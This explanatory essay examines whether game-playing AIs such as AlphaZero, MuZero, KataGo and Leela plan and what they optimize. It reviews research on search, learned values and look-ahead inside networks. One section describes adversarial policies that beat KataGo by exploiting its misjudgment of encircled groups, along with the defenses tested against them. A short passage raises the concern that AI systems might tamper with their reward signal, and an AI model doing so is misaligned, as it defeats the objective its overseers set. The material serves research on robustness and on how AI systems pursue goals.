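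### When planning helps

MuZero uses search to choose moves during training, to compute the network's training targets, and to choose moves after training. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed these uses in different combinations and tested the resulting agents on eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, Atari games, simulated robot control and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They scored the agents on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0% and the full program gets 100%.

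| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to compute targets) | 46.7% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Computing targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing moves after training | 100% |

Most of the gain from search came from using it during training. Once the network had learned from those searches, its policy could play most of the tasks nearly as well without search. Only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from search after training. Searching two steps ahead during training was enough to learn a reasonable policy, even in Sokoban and Go.

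Errors in the learned model don't seem to be the main reason that longer searches add little in many games. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the model with the true simulator after training, the median gain across the tasks was only about two percentage points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but there the simulator also revealed facts the player can't see, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

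Another experiment replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every move without using the policy. Performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, trying each action once and choosing the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the policy with no search. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value function makes larger errors about moves that the policy rarely chooses. A search that considers all moves equally will tend to pick moves that the value function overrates, as Berliner's chess programs did. The policy therefore reduces the effect of errors in MuZero's value function as well as in its model.

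Search also helped agents little in unfamiliar surroundings. The researchers trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Ms. Pacman and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. Scores were somewhat better with the true simulator, but still far below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved.

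### New levels and new tasks

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) reports more encouraging results on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that can generate endless new levels. Agents trained on 500 levels of each game and were tested on levels they had not seen. A comparison agent used Q-learning, which learns the value of each action directly and does not plan. It scored 0.36, where 1 is the highest possible score. Training it to predict values and rewards five steps ahead, still without planning, raised its score to 0.45, and full MuZero scored 0.50. About two-thirds of MuZero's advantage over Q-learning thus came from learning a model, even without using it to plan.

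Scores rose further when Anand and colleagues trained the model to learn more about its surroundings than value equivalence requires. MuZero scored 0.57 when it was also trained to reconstruct the screen, and 0.64 when it was also trained to predict its own future hidden states. They also trained a decoder on ordinary MuZero's hidden states without letting the decoder influence them. In one game, the hidden state contained the character's exact position at the current moment but no longer did after five imagined steps. A value-equivalent model can in principle discard whatever doesn't affect the reward, but rewards alone apparently gave the network too little information to learn what did affect it.

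The new Procgen levels had the same goals as the training levels, so Anand and colleagues used Meta-World to test agents on new goals. Meta-World is a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as picking up or pushing an object, and the reward depends on the task. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks and 26.5% of attempts at new ones, compared with 6.8% on the new ones for Q-learning. With 45 training tasks, MuZero's success rate on new tasks was only 17.7%, and reconstructing the image made almost no difference.

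Further training on the new tasks raised MuZero's success rate to 94.1% on the smaller benchmark, compared with 80.1% for Q-learning. On the larger one, the two were about equal, with MuZero at 76.7% and Q-learning at 78.1%.

Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak transfer. The agent has to find out what the new task rewards before it can plan for it, and this exploration may be the main obstacle. The training data also came from attempts at the old tasks, so the model may be inaccurate about movements that only the new tasks require. Finally, a value-equivalent model may give too much weight to features that mattered for the old rewards. The last two explanations would count against treating MuZero's goal as a separate, replaceable part, because the model used in the search would also be partly specific to the old goal.

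## What a trained game player optimizes: reward or learned value

AlphaZero's search uses a real result only when a line of play reaches the end of the game, and MuZero's search never uses one. Otherwise, both programs compare numbers produced by a trained network. People therefore disagree about whether such a program optimizes the reward or a learned substitute that may not always match it.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about machine learning, have argued at length about whether a trained game player optimizes reward or learned value. They broadly agree on how AlphaZero works, but they disagree, partly about terminology and partly about how much the network's errors matter once the program searches.

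### Reward as a training signal

Since 2022, Turner has argued that trained agents don't optimize reward. Turner doesn't expect deep reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train a neural network, to produce agents that mainly value reward for its own sake. Reward changes the network during training, and what the agent pursues afterward depends on those changes. For example, if people reward a robot for picking up trash, training strengthens the parts of the network that led it to recognize the trash, move toward it and put it away. The robot may end up seeking trash rather than reward.

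Simple policy-gradient methods, which train a policy directly and don't plan, fit this description well. Suppose an agent takes action a in state s and then collects a total reward R. The method changes the network's weights by

Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability the network gave the action, the gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely, and α is a small learning rate. If α is 0.01 and the gradient for one weight is 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the weight by 0.005 and a reward of 10 raises it by 0.05. The reward sets the size of the step. It need not be an input to the network, and it drops out of the calculation when training ends. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, accordingly describes reward functions as tools for controlling updates to a network.

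One reader of that post objected that an agent that training has optimized to get reward differs only in capability from one that is motivated to get reward. The reader argued that a strong enough agent would do better if it had learned to work out how to get reward in each new situation. This prediction is about agents that face many kinds of task. AlphaZero trains on one game with one scoring rule, so we can't use it to test the prediction.

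Turner accepts that some programs do optimize reward. One is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, which considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. A tree search that scored all its final positions by the actual reward would also optimize reward. The dispute is about whether AlphaZero is close enough to such a search to count as optimizing reward.

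### The exchange over AlphaZero

In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Gwern complained that people who repeat Turner's slogan dismiss programs like AlphaZero as annoying exceptions, as though no advanced AI would ever plan or search. Turner replied that AlphaZero is not an exception. Its network learns from game results to score positions, and its search then improves on those scores. Turner thinks this doesn't imply that the whole system optimizes the reward signal. It might optimize something that correlated with reward in the past, "like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger". He would call reward the target if most of the program's "optimization power" came from searching on the reward itself, but he denied that it does.

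Gwern answered that search makes AlphaZero optimize reward in every sense that Turner had listed. If the program searches long enough, it builds the complete game tree, where every line ends in a real result and the network's estimates no longer affect the answer. If the network overvalued captured pieces, search would show that a particular capture loses, and the program would not make it. Gwern therefore regards the network as a cache, or amortization, of the search, and thinks it absurd to say that adding a cache to a function changes what the function computes.

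AlphaZero's network is only partly like a cache. An ordinary cache stores answers that a program has already computed and returns them unchanged, so it affects only speed, as good move ordering does in alpha-beta search. AlphaZero's network also scores positions that no search has examined, and it can be wrong about them. With a limited number of simulations, such an error may change the move the program plays. The network is a cache in Gwern's sense only if more search in the current game or more training removes the errors.

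In an earlier discussion, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that an agent usually judges an imagined future with a learned value function because it cannot look up the real reward. If it is planning toward anything, it is planning toward a high learned value. Byrnes gave AlphaZero as an example, except for lines of play that reach the end of the game. He acknowledged that the learned values might approach the true ones over time, but he expected this to fail for an artificial general intelligence, which would face a changing world, far more possible actions than it could try, and some actions that it could not undo.

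Another commenter on Turner's post took a position between the two, describing programs like AlphaGo as a search that directly maximizes reward, guided by heuristics learned from the results of earlier searches. This description of the design is accurate, but it does not establish which part determines a given move.

### A move that depends on search depth

Suppose a chess program uses minimax to choose between two moves, W and M, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. W wins by force, but the win is seven plies away, and until then the evaluation function scores the line at only +0.2. M leads to positions scored at +0.6, but it loses by force at the tenth ply.

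| Search depth | Score of W | Score of M | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 plies | +0.2 | +0.6 | M |
| 7 plies | +1 | +0.6 | W |
| 10 plies | +1 | −1 | W |

The five-ply search plays M, a losing move, because the evaluation function scores it highest. A search two plies deeper reaches the win. The function still overrates M, but this no longer affects the choice because no estimate can exceed the score of a certain win.

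Changing one part of the program at a time shows that the learned value determines the move in the five-ply search, while the result determines it in the seven-ply search. If a programmer lowers the evaluation of M from +0.6 to +0.1, the five-ply search switches to W, and the seven-ply search still plays W. If the programmer instead reverses the scoring of results, so that a win counts as −1, the five-ply search still plays M because it never reaches a result, but the seven-ply search scores W at −1 and switches to M.

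Turner's description of the program therefore fits a middle game in which every line of search stops at an estimate, while Gwern's fits an ending that the search can play out. The horizon effect also fits Turner's description, because the program gives away material to protect a score that a deeper search would show to be wrong.

AlphaZero would move from one case to the other more gradually because it averages the values from all its visits. If its first 50 visits to W averaged 0.2, it would need more than 50 further visits that reach the forced win to raise W's average above 0.6.

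### The distance to the limit

Gwern's argument is about what happens in the limit, and the mathematics supports it under certain conditions. AlphaZero's kind of search converges on the minimax value in games like chess. Schrittwieser and colleagues add that it converges on the best policy in single-player problems. The search reaches the true value of a chess position only if the game must eventually end and the search uses the real rules and results, keeps visiting every legal move, and runs an unlimited number of simulations.

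AlphaZero meets all of these except the last. The second term of its selection rule keeps growing for a neglected move, and c, which the earlier examples treated as fixed, also rises slowly with the number of visits N:

c = 1.25 + log((N + 19,653) / 19,652).

So a move with any probability above zero will eventually get another visit, however bad it looks, but this can take a long time. Suppose values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the leading move averages 0.7 and gets nearly all the visits. The network gives a winning sacrifice a probability of only 0.001. An untried move starts with a value of 0, and each early visit to the sacrifice returns 0.2 because the network also undervalues the positions that follow. The formula then gives these totals.

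| Visit to the sacrifice | Simulations from the current position |
|---|---|
| First | about 67,000 |
| Second | about 107,000 |
| Hundredth | about 33 million |

In its training games, which used 800 simulations per move, AlphaZero would almost never try this sacrifice unless the random noise favored it. At the speed of its matches against Stockfish, about 60,000 positions a second, it would first try the sacrifice after little more than a second, but it would need about nine minutes to visit it a hundred times. Even a hundred visits may be too few to find a win several plies later, because the network can also give low probabilities to the right moves there, so the search may miss them.

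We can therefore infer little about any particular move from convergence in the limit. A search with exact rules and unlimited time would eventually lose any preference for captured pieces, but that preference can still decide a move in a real game, where search time is limited.

Training is a second way to correct the network, and it works even when the search is far from its limit. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero learned an effective policy in the Atari game Ms. Pacman with only six simulations per move. The game has eight possible actions, so the search could not try every action even once. It was enough for the search to make a small improvement at each move over a great many games. This supports Gwern's claim that the system as a whole corrects its errors, but training corrects them only in the kinds of situation it produces.

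### Three conditions for planning on a learned value

In an earlier discussion under the post *Non-myopia stories*, a commenter gave three conditions under which an agent that plans on its own estimates would get the best outcomes. The agent's predictions must be accurate enough that the highest-rated action is among the best. The environment must contain nothing that exploits the remaining errors. And there must be no policy that does as well without planning and is easier for training to find. The commenter doubted that all three would hold outside toy problems, and thought the first already failed in Go.

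Gwern considered the first condition usually irrelevant because an agent often has few options. A rat in a T-shaped maze can only go left or right, so it has nothing to push to an extreme. Overestimating an action's value can even be useful, since it leads the agent to try the action and learn from the result.

How much the errors matter does depend on how many options there are. Suppose all the options are equally good, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-looking of two options will be overrated by about 0.06 on average, and the best-looking of a thousand by about 0.32. A game tree has far more than a thousand lines, although correlated errors and the opponent's replies reduce the effect. The maze is therefore a favorable case. (Turner has separately argued against designing agents to optimize evaluations of plans at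 all, partly because of this kind of error.)

On the second condition, Gwern replied that agents that don't plan are no safer from exploitation and tend to be more vulnerable to it. On the third, he pointed out that the best Go programs plan. Schrittwieser and colleagues found some supporting evidence outside Go. When they replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, the resulting program learned Ms. Pacman more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

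These replies make a good case that planning beats not planning, but the commenter's first two conditions concern whether a planner's choices match the real objective. The strongest program at a game can still evaluate some positions incorrectly, and an opponent who knows which ones can steer the game toward them.

### The limit of MuZero's search

With unlimited simulations, MuZero's search would converge on the best play in its learned model, as judged by its learned values. It doesn't meet one of the conditions for converging on the best play in the true game, because beyond the current position it relies on the learned model instead of real results.

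In the example with W and M, suppose MuZero's model correctly predicts the first few moves after M but still scores the line at +0.6 at the tenth ply, where the real game is lost. AlphaZero's search would get −1 there from the rules. MuZero's would get +0.6, and might still get it at the twentieth ply. More simulations wouldn't correct MuZero's score, because the real result isn't anywhere in the tree.

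Gwern could reply that the model is a second cache, and that training brings it closer to the real game too. This seems nearly true in Go. MuZero didn't fall behind AlphaZero when both searched a hundred times as long as in training, as it should have if its model had contained errors that long searches could easily find and exploit. In Atari games, very long searches did slight harm, as one would expect if the search was approaching the best play in an imperfect model.

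MuZero also helps apply Turner's test of where most of the optimization power comes from. DeepMind's comparison of AlphaGo Zero with and without search can't settle this, because the search used both real results and learned values. MuZero matched AlphaZero in board games with only learned values at the ends of its search lines. AlphaZero may still rely on real results in some positions, especially in endings, and MuZero's network differs in other ways. But the comparison between MuZero and AlphaZero favors Turner's view of where the playing strength comes from, at least after training.

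The argument that MuZero's target is reward has to rest on its training. Its search uses values learned from real wins and losses, and more training would usually bring those values closer to the real results. Gwern similarly points out that the AlphaZero network's estimates derive from the reward. Turner accepts that reward shaped the network but doesn't think this makes reward its goal.

### Winning, margins and the reward signal

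Gwern also cites how Go programs behave when they are ahead. Programs that used MCTS became known for giving up stones or territory to make a win more certain, and for taking large risks when behind. Their searches passed back only whether a line won or lost, so a win by half a point counted as much as a win by thirty.

Suppose a safe move wins 98% of the time, usually by a single point, and a greedy move wins 90% of the time, usually by 20 points. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the safe move is worth 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 and the greedy move 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The program plays the safe move, even though it may lose some territory. A program that optimized mainly for captured stones or territory would play the greedy move.

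This is good evidence that these programs play to win rather than to maximize their margin. It is weaker evidence about the role of search, because a value network that has learned to predict wins and losses would also rate the safe move higher, even if the search never reached the end of the game. Programmers can change the behavior by changing the score. David Wu, who developed KataGo, an open-source Go program modeled on AlphaZero, added a small bonus for points so that it would waste less territory when winning.

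Turner lists winning among the things AlphaZero might optimize, so he could accept everything Gwern says about Go programs and still deny that they optimize the reward signal. In a board game, optimizing for winning is very hard to tell apart from optimizing for reward, because the program's code calculates the reward from the final position and gives it only for a win.

Reward and learned value differ if someone changes the code after training so that a loss returns +1. If the change is to the code that scores finished games inside AlphaZero's search, the program will steer toward any loss it can reach, while its network will still assign high values to positions that used to lead to wins. If the change is only to the code that gives out rewards in training games, and training does not resume, AlphaZero will play exactly as before. MuZero will play as before in either case.

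Neither program could plan such a change, because their world models cover moves on a board and not the computer that calculates the reward. An agent can aim at its own reward signal only if its model includes that signal. Much of the worry about reward-seeking AI is that a system might tamper with the signal, and AlphaZero's behavior can't show whether a more general system would.

### Piece values in AlphaZero's network

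Turner mentioned capturing pieces as a possible target. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied how much weight AlphaZero's network gives to pieces at different stages of training. In one test, they tried to predict the network's value for a position from the difference between the two sides' counts of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Fitting this prediction gives each type of piece a weight, much like the weights in Shannon's formula.

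The network started with random weights and no built-in piece values, so the piece values fitted to its early evaluations carried no useful information. As training continued, the fitted values approached the conventional ones that chess players use. Piece counts predicted the network's evaluations well fairly early in training, and subtler features such as mobility and king safety became important later.

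The network thus went through a stage when it evaluated positions largely by material. A search using the network at that stage would have pursued material in most middle-game positions. Material is the kind of correlate Turner had in mind. Further training then reduced the network's dependence on material by adding other predictors of the result, which is the correction Gwern describes.

The method is limited because a formula based on piece counts can predict the network's output without matching how the network computes it. Pieces also help win games, so even a network that estimated the chance of winning perfectly would give higher values to positions with an extra queen. A useful estimate differs from a mistaken preference in how the program values positions where material is misleading. Some of these positions occur in ordinary games, such as sound sacrifices, and the network can learn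 from those in training, but an opponent can look for others that ordinary games hardly ever contain.

### The attacks on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs only to beat KataGo. The attacking program learned by playing against KataGo, whose network stayed fixed. Its tree search worked normally at its own moves but used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, whereas AlphaZero assumes that its opponent plays as it does. The attacker could therefore find lines that were bad against a good player but worked against KataGo.

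The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, while the board still held some of the attacker's stones that human players would agree were dead. Those stones made it lose under the computer scoring rules used in the match. Critics considered this a technicality. A second attack wins under ordinary scoring as well. The attacker makes a small living group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo could often save the ring if it responded in time, but its network rates the stones as safe until it is too late.

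This second attacker won more than 99% of its games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, the attacker still won more than 97%. It won about 72% when KataGo used ten million visits per move, far more than anyone would use in a normal game.

More search helped KataGo, as expected from the convergence argument, but very slowly. Capturing a large ring takes many moves, so most lines stop before the capture and return the network's confident score. The policy also gives little probability to moves that would rescue a group the network evaluates as safe, so the search is slow to try them. Each error makes the other harder for the search to correct. Searching the complete game tree would avoid both problems, but ten million visits cover a negligible part of it.

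The attacker is a poor Go player in general, and human amateurs can beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the ring strategy from the attacker's games and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play.

Gwern did not think these attacks were relevant when the commenter on *Non-myopia stories* raised them, because agents that don't plan are usually even easier to fool. KataGo did worst without search, which supports his point. But its results also bear on his claim that a network's errors disappear. After training on a vast number of games against itself, and with more search than it needed to beat any human, KataGo still lost most of its games to one plan. Self-play rarely produces large rings under attack, so training had few chances to correct the network's values for those positions.

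None of this shows that KataGo has a goal other than winning. A human player who misjudges a group is still trying to win, and it is natural to describe KataGo as making the same kind of mistake. A bad move can be called a mistake, rather than a sign of a different goal, if the program would change it after searching further. KataGo uses the real rules, so its blunder is a mistake by this test, even if correcting it would take an impractical amount of search. No amount of search would correct an error in MuZero's learned model; only more training could. A goal realist may want to know whether such an error belongs to MuZero's beliefs or to its goal, while a goal reductionist would say that the network's numbers aren't divided into beliefs and goals.

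### Defenses

If training removes errors, it should be able to remove this one. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to do this and trained a new attacker against each defended program.

KataGo's developers had supplied the first defense by adding positions based on the ring attack to its training games. The improved program did well against the original attacker, but a new attacker beat it in 91% of games. For the second defense, the researchers alternated over several rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. A new attacker at the end still won 81% of games.

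The third defense changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighboring areas, and this might explain why it misjudges a ring that stretches across the board. The researchers instead trained a program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. An attacker beat it in 78% of games, so the weakness doesn't come only from the convolutional design.

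Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the ring strategy. The defended programs had learned to handle the examples in their training, but not a general rule for judging whether a ring of stones is alive. Human players who understand the rule can apply it to rings of any shape. The experiments don't rule out that much more training could teach the programs to do the same. But the experiments used Go, where the rules are exact, the reward is never in doubt, and a program can generate as many practice games as its computers allow.

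## Chess networks that play without a search program

Programmers wrote the search in KataGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, so these programs can't show whether training alone would produce search or a goal that guides it. Chess networks that play without a search program are better evidence, because any looking ahead has to happen inside the network, where researchers can try to find it.

### Strength without search

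In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to imitate Stockfish. The network had 270 million parameters. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, which took about 8,864 days of computing in total. The network learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chance after a move.

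To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move, about thirty times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest prediction. Leela Chess Zero's policy network needs only one run per position. A value network can also play without a tree search, but it needs the written rules to produce the position after each legal move, so it looks one ply ahead.

Ruoss and colleagues entered all of these in a tournament and gave them 10,000 puzzles from Lichess. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player found the whole sequence of moves.

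| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | One ply | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full program | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | None | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | One ply | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full program | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
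| Network imitating Stockfish | None | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Search still makes a large difference. It adds 566 Elo points to Leela's policy network, so the full program should score about 96% against the network alone. (AlphaGo Zero's search added more than 2,000 points in Go, on a different scale.) The network that imitates Stockfish is rated 412 points below it, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap.

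On Lichess, the same network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions that a program would play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* puts the full engines Stockfish and Leela at 3,652 and 3,444 in April 2026, but those ratings come from yet another pool, so subtracting the network's Lichess ratings from them wouldn't measure the effect of search.

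Memorization can't explain the results, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. Leela's developers train their networks for playing strength rather than imitation of Stockfish. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that one of these networks recognizes a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break through. The network finds the only move that draws and correctly rates the position as a draw.

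The network that imitates Stockfish can fail to win from a winning position. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, but Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so the network was trained to score a mate in three the same as a mate in five. Since it also has no record of its earlier moves, it may start one winning plan, switch to another, and eventually draw. Samuel's checkers program had the same problem. To avoid this in their network, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever both the network and Stockfish scored all five above 99%.

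### One puzzle inside Leela

A network could play this well by applying a very large number of rules about the current position. For example, it could recognize from the pattern on the board that a knight move attacks two pieces at once, which is often good. It could also work out what happens after the move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela's policy network looks ahead in this way.

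This network keeps 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them through 15 layers. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. Each head assigns every pair of squares a weight that determines how much information goes from one to the other. After the last layer, the network scores a move using only the numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

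In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues studied, White's only winning move is knight to g6, and Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the numbers for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook doesn't reach h4 until the third ply. The researchers checked this in three ways.

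**Activation patching** replaces some of the numbers a network computes for one chess position with those it computes for another. The researchers make a second board with one small change, on h6 in this puzzle, that spoils the solution. They run the network on both boards, then run it again on the original, replacing the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the right move becomes less likely, the replaced numbers held information the network needed.

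In the early layers, patching has a large effect only at h6, because the boards differ only there. In the late layers, it has the largest effect at g6, because the network computes its score for the knight move from that square. In the middle layers, patching matters most at h4.

The same pattern appeared across 22,500 puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log odds, which for a move with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). In layer 10, patching the square where the third ply lands lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged a drop of 0.55, which would take 50% to 37%.

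**Ablation** removes something instead of replacing it. One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the square where the third ply lands to the square where the first ply lands (h4 to g6 in this example). Jenner and colleagues set the attention weight between those two squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect.

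They also found heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, they would stop the rook heads from passing information out of h4, which should keep the network from computing what a rook on h4 attacks. In 60% of the puzzles they tested this way, blocking the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

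**Probing** tests whether the network's numbers contain a particular fact. The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the third ply's landing square from those numbers, given the first move's landing square. It was right in 92% of puzzles. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights was right in only 15%, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

Patching and ablation show that Leela's choice of move depends on these squares, which a probe alone cannot show because it can find information that the network never uses. The three tests together make a convincing case that the network looks ahead in some positions. They don't show how often it does so, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that a much smaller network failed and in which Leela gave each of the solver's correct moves a probability of at least 50%. In 83% of these puzzles, compared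 with 47% in the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining puzzles.

Looking ahead along one line is also less than a search, which has to compare several. Jenner and colleagues did not test for comparison.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh plies. A probe recovered some information about the seventh ply, the solver's fourth move, but with low accuracy. Cruz thinks this depth is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

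The mechanism also varies with the type of puzzle. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's landing square and the third ply lands elsewhere. When all three plies land on different squares, no single head matters much. Some heads behave differently if checkmate is near. Leela seems to have learned several partly separate methods for different tactical patterns, unlike a search program, which follows the same procedure in every position. Even so, the third, fifth and seventh plies seem to involve similar computations, which suggests that the network reuses part of its method at different depths.

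Cruz used 609 puzzles to look for evidence that Leela considers more than one line. When he disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often switched to the first move of the other. One would expect this if the network had worked out both lines and compared them, but a network that scored each first move separately could behave the same way.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a newer Leela network's computation into simpler components, such as one that responds to a player's own pawns. For the network's top two moves in a position, the study listed the 100 components that most affected each. The lists overlapped by only about 7%, and by under 2% when the network ranked one move well above the other. The network therefore seems to score candidate moves mostly separately and in parallel, whereas a tree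 search uses the result of one line to decide which line to examine next.

### Solutions that the last layer discards

Look-ahead inside a network only helps if it affects the move the network plays. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move the Leela network studied by Jenner and colleagues would play if its computation stopped early. They switched off the updates from the later layers and passed what remained to the network's usual output stage. Play got stronger as more layers were included.

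| Layers switched off | Tournament rating |
|---|---|
| Last three | 1,121 |
| Last two | 1,361 |
| Last one | 1,731 |
| None | 2,264 |

This steady improvement didn't hold for individual puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the right move first but the network's final choice was a different move. The right move was typically a sacrifice or another forcing move, and the network replaced it with a safe one.

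The tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones, which suggests that the right answers were not just luck from having so many layers to read. Probes predicted the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one case, setting the single attention weight to zero lowered the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the look-ahead was still supporting that move even though the network went on to prefer another.

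To find out what outweighed it, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's move probabilities would change features such as king safety. They scored the features with terms from an old handwritten Stockfish evaluation function. For a feature c, the measure is

Σ π(m) Δc(m),

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives move m and Δc(m) is the change in the feature after the move. Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 0.40 of a pawn and a quiet move raises it by 0.20. A layer that gives them 60% and 40% has a preference of −0.24 + 0.08 = −0.16. If the final layer gives them 20% and 80%, its preference is −0.08 + 0.16 = +0.08. Across many positions, the early and middle layers leaned toward threats and attacks on the enemy king. The late layers put more emphasis on the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats.

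The researchers then adjusted the numbers in the second-to-last layer in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This technique, called steering, recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 lost ones. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

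This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but some of the recovered moves may have another explanation. Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than uncover solutions the network had already found. Puzzle solutions are usually attacking moves, so a network that attacks more will solve more puzzles, whether or not it has calculated why the attack works.

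Safe moves are also often right in ordinary games, and the last layer, which discards these solutions, adds 533 points to the network's tournament rating. The network seems to fail on these puzzles because it applies a generally useful preference for safe moves to positions where a different move is right. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the overridden puzzles, the search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution.

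The network's value output scored the right move higher in 97.0% of the overridden puzzles. Playing by policy alone does not use this output, because that would require trying each move and scoring the resulting position. Leela's search program does this, and with enough simulations the full engine recovers the solutions. It needs more simulations than it would with move probabilities from the second-to-last layer.

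A chess network playing without search can rank a checkmate in one below another move. In a position that Lin and colleagues studied, White's queen, supported by a bishop, can take a pawn on h7 with checkmate. The newer Leela network gives this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing a white pawn on g2 that has nothing to do with the checkmate raises the queen move to 91.7%. Switching off the component that detects this pawn has almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defense. Their detailed account of the cause comes from one position, but the result is striking because any program that searched one ply with the written rules would play the mate.

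### Planning in Sokoban

Leela's networks learned from search programs that people had written. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied was trained on searches by an earlier Leela, and the network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish. Their look-ahead could therefore be a compressed copy of the search that produced the training data. Researchers have used Sokoban to test whether reward alone can produce planning. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

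Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned Sokoban through 250 million steps of play. Its training was model-free, so nobody gave it a world model or a search. Its design helps, however, because its internal numbers form a grid that matches the board, and it runs its three layers three times before each step.

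Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction, and another to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both probes predicted far more accurately from the network's internal numbers than from the board itself. The predicted pushes usually joined into paths from boxes to targets.

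The network revised these paths as it computed. In one example, it planned a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the direct route proved impossible. It extended several routes at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Bush and colleagues compare this to a bidirectional search, which looks for a path from both ends. By altering the plan inside the network, they could make the agent follow a different one. These plans emerged during training at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computation before moving.

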